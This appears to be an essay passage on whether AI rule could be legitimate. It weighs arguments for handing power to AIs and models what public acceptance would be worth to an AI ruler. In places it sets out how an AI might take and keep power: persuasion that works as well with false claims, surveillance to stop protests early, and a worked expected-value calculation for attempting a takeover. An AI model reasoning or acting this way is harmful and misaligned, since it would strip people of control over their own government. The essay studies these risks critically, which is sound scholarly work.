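*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, an essay by the writer known as Bentham's Bulldog (2026) and published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that humanity should eventually hand over most high-stakes decisions to AIs. Bentham's Bulldog thinks AIs could be more virtuous than people, much better at difficult decisions, and fast enough to deal with very rapid technological change. These AIs should also be willing to revise their values after philosophical reflection. Almost every past society did things that now look monstrous, so Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first to get morality right, and dangerous to lock in its values.

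The essay sets six conditions. Before a handover, the AIs should be:

- aligned, with strong evidence that they are not secretly scheming
- good at philosophy and interested in finding moral truths
- unwilling to lock in their current values
- coherent, with preferences that change only for good reasons
- intelligent enough for the decisions they would make
- tested on lower-stakes work, such as running a company

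Bentham's Bulldog answers the worry about disenfranchising humans in several ways. Digital minds may one day vastly outnumber people, so keeping humans in charge could disenfranchise nearly everyone. Humans could keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. And democratic participation may be valuable mainly because it leads to good decisions. People already hand over power to elected representatives, and they don't let children vote.

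Voters can remove representatives, though, and children outgrow their parents' authority. Also, if digital minds had votes, whoever could copy one a million times could decide an election. The essay's safeguard against power grabs is to require AIs from rival companies to agree before they receive power, with investigators checking for collusion. That would make it harder for one company to take over, but AIs trained on much the same data might agree because they shared the same mistakes.

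The argument is also weakest on knowability. Bentham's Bulldog proposes asking professional philosophers whether an AI is better at philosophy than the best humans. This could show that the AI argues well, but philosophers disagree about the answers, so it couldn't show that the AI had found them. To learn whether what the AI values is objectively good, people would have to ask the AI. Yet the essay's case for replacing human judgement depends heavily on decisions that people would reject, such as drastic action to reduce wild animals' suffering. If there are moral truths about wild animals, an AI that acted on them might help people do what they have reason to do, as the service conception requires. But people would see an AI overriding almost everybody's wishes for reasons they found absurd, and a malfunctioning AI would look the same to them.

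For similar reasons, the essay opposes a human veto, comparing it to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The comparison would be fair if everyone agreed on what counted as winning. However, Bentham's Bulldog wants an early handover to be reversible by some legal process. An AI that humans could really remove would not be an AI ruler in the sense used here, and the republican objection to it would be much weaker.

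Even if the essay is right, it supports a handover by humans with the authority to make one. It doesn't show that an AI could take power without being asked and then claim obedience because it governed well.

### What the public objects to

For Abiri, legitimacy is a matter of public recognition, so even a sound philosophical argument for AI rule would not be enough to make it legitimate. But Abiri's three principles for regulating AI resemble what the philosophers ask for. Integration means making the rules in institutions that people already treat as authoritative. Familiarity means presenting rules and reasons in forms that people recognise, and contestation means giving people an impartial review of decisions. Abiri's example of what happens without integration is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews decisions about what users may post. The board can improve how Meta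 moderates speech (Lazar's "how"), but it can't explain why Meta should have that power (Lazar's "who").

Many of the objections that researchers have recorded among the public also have a rough philosophical counterpart.

| Popular objection | Closest philosophical objection |
|---|---|
| AI should never make the rules, even if it decides more accurately | Estlund: being an expert doesn't make one the boss |
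| Humans should decide, because the AI is unaffected by its decisions | Lazar: authority should come from the people an institution serves |
| A few companies shouldn't control what everyone depends on | Lazar again, and Kolodny if the companies' owners become everyone's superiors |
| Nobody can see how the AI works | Danaher, and Lazar's duty to explain |
| People may be unable to challenge the AI's decisions | Pettit: power that people can't control makes them unfree |
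| An algorithm "doesn't know me personally" | Raz: an authority must serve the reasons that apply to its subjects |

The match is loose, since choosing an answer in a survey doesn't mean endorsing a theory. It still suggests that much popular resistance is more than prejudice against machines. Of these objections, a better AI could most easily answer the one about personal knowledge, by learning more about each person's circumstances. Greater ability would not answer the objection about who should decide, and it could make the AI harder to understand or challenge.

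Nothing in the table corresponds to the objection that machines can't feel. The service conception doesn't require an authority to feel anything, and Estlund, Lazar and Pettit would object just as much to an unelected ruler capable of great compassion.

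## What public acceptance would be worth to an AI that held power

An AI with no right to rule could still benefit if people believed it had one, because it would need less coercion. The size of the benefit depends on how many resources coercion would take, as a simple model helps to show.

### The price of obedience

A citizen is deciding whether to pay a tax. She complies if:

*L* + *pF* ≥ *g*

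*L* is the weight she gives to her felt duty to obey, *p* is the chance that the ruler detects her if she doesn't pay, *F* is the penalty, and *g* is what she gains by not paying. All except *p* are in euros. To make her comply, the ruler needs:

*p* ≥ (*g* − *L*)/*F*

Suppose the gain from not paying is €100 and the penalty is €500. The table shows how often the ruler must inspect ten million such people if each is inspected at most once a year and an inspection always detects non-payment.

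| Attitude to the ruler | *L* | Chance of detection needed | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels a duty to obey | 60 | 0.08 | 0.8 million |
| Feels no duty | 0 | 0.20 | 2 million |
| Resents the ruler | −50 | 0.30 | 3 million |

A negative *L* means she would give up money just to defy the ruler. A ruler whom people accept therefore needs little more than a quarter as many inspections as one they resent. The numbers are invented, but the students in Trento paid some tax even when they knew nobody would check, so *L* can be above zero.

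Harsher penalties are a substitute for acceptance. If people feel no duty to obey, raising the penalty to €1,250 also lowers the necessary chance of detection to 0.08. But people may resent a penalty they think is excessive. If *L* then fell to −50, the necessary chance would rise to 0.12, undoing a third of the reduction.

In the model, a high average level of acceptance may also be worth less than it seems. If nine million people feel a duty of 60 and one million are resentful, a ruler that wants everyone to pay must still make 3 million inspections if it can't tell the two groups apart, compared with about 1 million if it can. An AI that knew a lot about each person would be unusually good at telling them apart, so it could benefit more from partial acceptance than human governments do.

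### When inspection is nearly free

Raising *L* from 0 to 60 saves 1.2 million inspections a year, or €120 million at €100 each. If an AI could inspect someone's accounts for one cent, the same increase would save only €12,000 a year, so the AI would have little financial reason to seek acceptance. It could check everybody instead. With certain detection and a penalty of €500, even someone who would give up €400 to defy the AI would pay.

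Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They worry that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any AI seizing power, as AI takes over the work that people now do in all three. Even autocrats need people to staff their security forces, and most states need their citizens' taxes and labour. Kulveit and colleagues think this is a large part of why states educate people and give them a say. They compare the future they fear to states that live on oil revenue, which have less need to listen to their citizens.

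AI would also let a government watch far more people and replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. On this account, public acceptance becomes less valuable to any ruler, whether an AI or a human using AI.

Easy inspection is the main limit on the argument that an AI ruler would need legitimacy, but it works only when breaking a rule leaves evidence. An AI could easily see an undeclared payment, but would find it much harder to tell whether a witness had kept quiet about what she saw. It would also have to punish the people it caught, and punishment may still take substantial resources after detection no longer does.

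### What acceptance would still buy

The cost of punishment matters most when many people disobey together. Suppose the AI detects everyone who doesn't pay but can punish only one million people a year. If all ten million refuse at once, each has a 10% chance of punishment, and the expected penalty is only €50. Someone who feels no duty to pay will keep refusing, because refusing saves her €100. Someone whose sense of duty is worth €60 to her will go back to paying, because the duty and the expected penalty together come to €110. Acceptance can therefore prevent a mass refusal even when inspection is free.

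An AI might automate punishment too. It could perhaps freeze ten million bank accounts as easily as one, but that would also stop most of the country's trade. This would deter the AI only if it still needed a human economy.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for treating the public as passive. Jedlička expects that people whose livelihoods depend on AI could form a bloc of "AI loyalists", and that people who had lost jobs or autonomy could organise against them. The historical examples include the English textile workers known as Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s.

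These examples show that people resist, but they are weak evidence that resistance succeeds. Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and an AI whose soldiers were machines might find a revolt easier to suppress.

Jedlička's stronger point is that people may react to the expectation of very powerful AI before it arrives, and that this reaction could cause great upheaval. An AI seeking power would then meet resistance while it still relied on human police, engineers and power-station staff, any of whom could stop cooperating. Acceptance would be worth most to it during that period, and perhaps very little twenty years later.

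Acceptance might also lead people to work harder. An inspector can check that a teacher turned up and covered the syllabus, but it is much harder to check whether she cared if the children understood it. Workers put less effort into a task when an algorithm had assigned it, so people who merely tolerated an AI ruler might do much of their work half-heartedly. This wouldn't matter to the AI if machines did all the work it wanted done.

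Public acceptance would also give an AI better information. People who accept a ruler are more likely to report a cracked bridge, or to admit that a new policy has made their lives worse. An AI that wanted people to live well would need to know these things, while one that cared only about staying in power would mainly need to know about threats, which it could learn from surveillance. An AI that doesn't care about people would therefore have the least reason to keep seeking their acceptance once it no longer needed their help.

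### Acceptance without an informed choice

An AI that did want acceptance might get it without people ever having made an informed choice to be governed by it, for example because they depend on what it provides. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if AI did most of the work, governments might distribute the wealth it produced. People would then depend for their income on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

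In the compliance model, this dependence raises the penalty. If a household could lose a yearly payment of €20,000 for not paying a €100 tax, a 0.5% chance of detection would be enough to make it pay out of fear, even if it felt no duty to. But dependence can also produce acceptance, because someone whose insulin comes from a system run by the AI has good reason to want the AI to stay. She might say so sincerely, and it would be hard for anyone, including her, to tell how much of her support came from having no alternative.

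An AI could also gain obedience through human officials. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state where politicians formally make the decisions but ask AI what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Citizens would still vote and see familiar politicians on the news. They might still feel a duty to obey, but to their human government rather than to the AI. The AI would need those officials to stay loyal and discreet, and the dispute over Vichy France makes it uncertain whether they would reduce resistance at all.

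The AI could also try to persuade people. The best evidence on how well this might work is in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026). *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in an online chat with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The table shows how far the human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the AI moved it than the humans did.

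| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans (points) | Extra effect of the AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

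The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, so a ruler that wanted to persuade people would gain little by sticking to the truth, at least in the short run.

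In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

These results are impressive, but changing an opinion or a small donation is not the same as securing obedience. Someone might give 21 pence more to a charity she already likes and still refuse to let an AI set her taxes. The participants were also paid to have the conversation, and nobody argued the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But people might discount an AI's arguments for its own right to rule because it would have an obvious interest in the answer.

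The effects also faded. When the researchers recontacted participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. An AI ruler could talk to everyone every day, so it might renew its effect indefinitely. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would do this or whether people would get tired of them.

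People might even persuade themselves to accept an AI's power. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on how ideologies spread, argues that because the risks of AI are painful to think about, people will be drawn to ideologies that present humanity's replacement by AI as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This is plausible, since people can live more easily with something they can't prevent if they think it is good. But it doesn't show that these ideologies are false, and one could probably tell a similar story about why frightening predictions spread.

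### Hidden dissent

Apparent acceptance may also conceal opposition. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for hiding what one wants because it seems safer. *Why Revolutions Appear Out Of Nowhere* (Appel, 2011) quotes his explanation of why revolutions surprise almost everyone. People who dislike their government tend to keep quiet while the opposition looks weak. A trivial event may then make the opposition look slightly stronger, and support for a government that had seemed unshakeable can collapse.

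Suppose ten people privately want the ruler gone, but each will protest only if enough others already do. The first needs nobody else, the second and third each need two others, the fourth needs three, the fifth needs four, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first person protests, but nobody joins him because everyone else is waiting for at least two protesters. An observer would take the other nine for loyal citizens and the protester for an eccentric.

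Now the police arrest the second person's brother, and she becomes willing to protest with only one other. She joins the first person, and two protesters are enough to bring out the third. The third brings out the fourth, and soon all ten are protesting. Only one person's attitude has changed, and only slightly. A poll taken the day before would not have predicted the protest, since nine out of ten would have claimed to support the ruler.

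Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview that people dislike falsifying their preferences and that doing so burdens them. This helps explain why they stop once it seems safe. It also fits the compliance model, in which each person who refuses makes punishment less likely for the others.

Genuine acceptance would protect an AI from this kind of collapse, because people who believed it had a right to rule wouldn't be waiting for a chance to protest. That acceptance would still have to last, and support based on good results can disappear in a crisis. Sincere support is worth far more to a ruler than the same level of obedience, although the two may look identical in a survey.

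An AI might be better than a human dictator at telling real acceptance from feigned acceptance. It could read private messages, work out who was close to protesting, and stop the first few protesters before anyone noticed them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that advanced AI could let a state predict unrest and shut it down early. But people who knew the AI was reading their messages would start to falsify those too, and the AI would then have a lot of data on how people behave when they fear it but less on what they want.

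A collapse of support also might not remove an AI from power. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 partly because soldiers, officials and the Soviet Union would not save them. An AI that controlled its own weapons and power supply might lose nearly all its support in a week and still go on ruling.

### Whether acceptance would tempt an AI to take power

Public acceptance could also affect whether an AI tries to take power in the first place. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, sets out what a rational AI would have to weigh before attempting a takeover. Apart from having suitable goals and the ability to plan, it would consider five things:

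- how satisfied it would be with its best option that doesn't involve a takeover
- how much it would value the world after a successful takeover
- how much it would dislike what it had to do along the way, such as lying or killing
- how likely the attempt was to succeed
- how bad it would be for the AI to try and fail

Carlsmith's framework is about AIs in general, but public opinion clearly fits into it. If people were ready to accept an AI ruler, an AI's attempt to take power would be more likely to succeed and would require less violence. The AI might also end up ruling a country that still worked.

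An example with invented numbers shows when public acceptance would affect an AI's decision to attempt a takeover. Success is worth 100 to the AI, after subtracting for anything it disliked doing, failure is worth −50, and its best peaceful option is worth 40. With a 50% chance of success, an attempt is worth 25 on average, so the AI should prefer peace. If a receptive public raised that chance to 70%, an attempt would be worth 55, and the AI should try. An AI with a 99% chance of success against a hostile public would try whether or not the public was receptive.

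Acceptance is therefore most important to an AI of middling power. This fits Carlsmith's main claim that the classic arguments for expecting a takeover rely on AIs that can take over very easily and in many different ways. For weaker AIs, the decision to attempt a takeover is much less clear, and people could influence it. They could make an attempt less attractive by being hard to win over, or by offering the AI a better peaceful option, such as some legal rights. Public willingness to obey AIs would thus encourage an attempt, while willingness to live with them on fair terms would discourage it.

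### A peaceful and lawful transfer

In a discussion below Carlsmith's essay, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that AIs would often do better to gain wealth and influence lawfully than through war, which is wasteful and risky. An AI could seek the right to sell its own labour, earn money and buy what it wanted. If it went to war instead, other AIs might join humans in fighting back. Barnett doesn't think AIs would all take the same side, so a future war might be between mixed coalitions of humans and AIs.

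This is a good reason to doubt that every powerful AI would attack, but it doesn't settle whether people should object if AIs came to power legally. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to Barnett that a "lawful and peaceful" takeover need not be voluntary. In one of his examples, AIs create an ideology so contagious that people agree to starve in order to feed a growing robot economy. In another, AIs get politicians to legalise heat pollution, and factories multiplying across the ocean floor boil the oceans.

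Kokotajlo admitted that these examples are extreme. Barnett answered that boiling the oceans would count as violent and unlawful, since the AIs had bribed the politicians, and Kokotajlo replied that they could have used legal lobbying. Barnett also argued that it is very hard to distinguish propaganda from honest argument about the future, and that most realistic cases would fall somewhere between the two. That is true, but it seems to help Kokotajlo at least as much, because if nobody can tell whether people were persuaded honestly, their agreement is weak evidence that they chose freely.

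Defenders of a peaceful transfer can point out that groups have lost power before without disaster. European aristocrats lost most of their political influence as their countries industrialised, but many remained rich, and nearly everyone else was better off. If AIs had feelings and interests, their gains might count morally too. Someone who objected to AIs growing rich by honest trade would then have to explain why other humans may do the same.

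One possible answer is that people are responsible for what they create, and should care which AIs end up with power. Another is that the aristocrats lived under laws made by other humans, who needed much the same food, land and air. A society run by AIs might decide, through proper procedures, that humans used too many resources, and gradually reduce their rights and numbers.

The dispute depends largely on how well the law would protect people once AIs had most of the power. In Barnett's scenario, property rights let humans and AIs trade for mutual benefit. Humans might live on their investments in an economy run by AIs, much as retired people already live comfortably on savings without working. But workers have a reason to protect pensions, because they expect to grow old themselves, and AIs would not have that reason. Kulveit and colleagues also think AI could come to draft and interpret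 laws and decide court cases. The property rights meant to protect humans would then depend on the AIs' continued willingness to uphold them.
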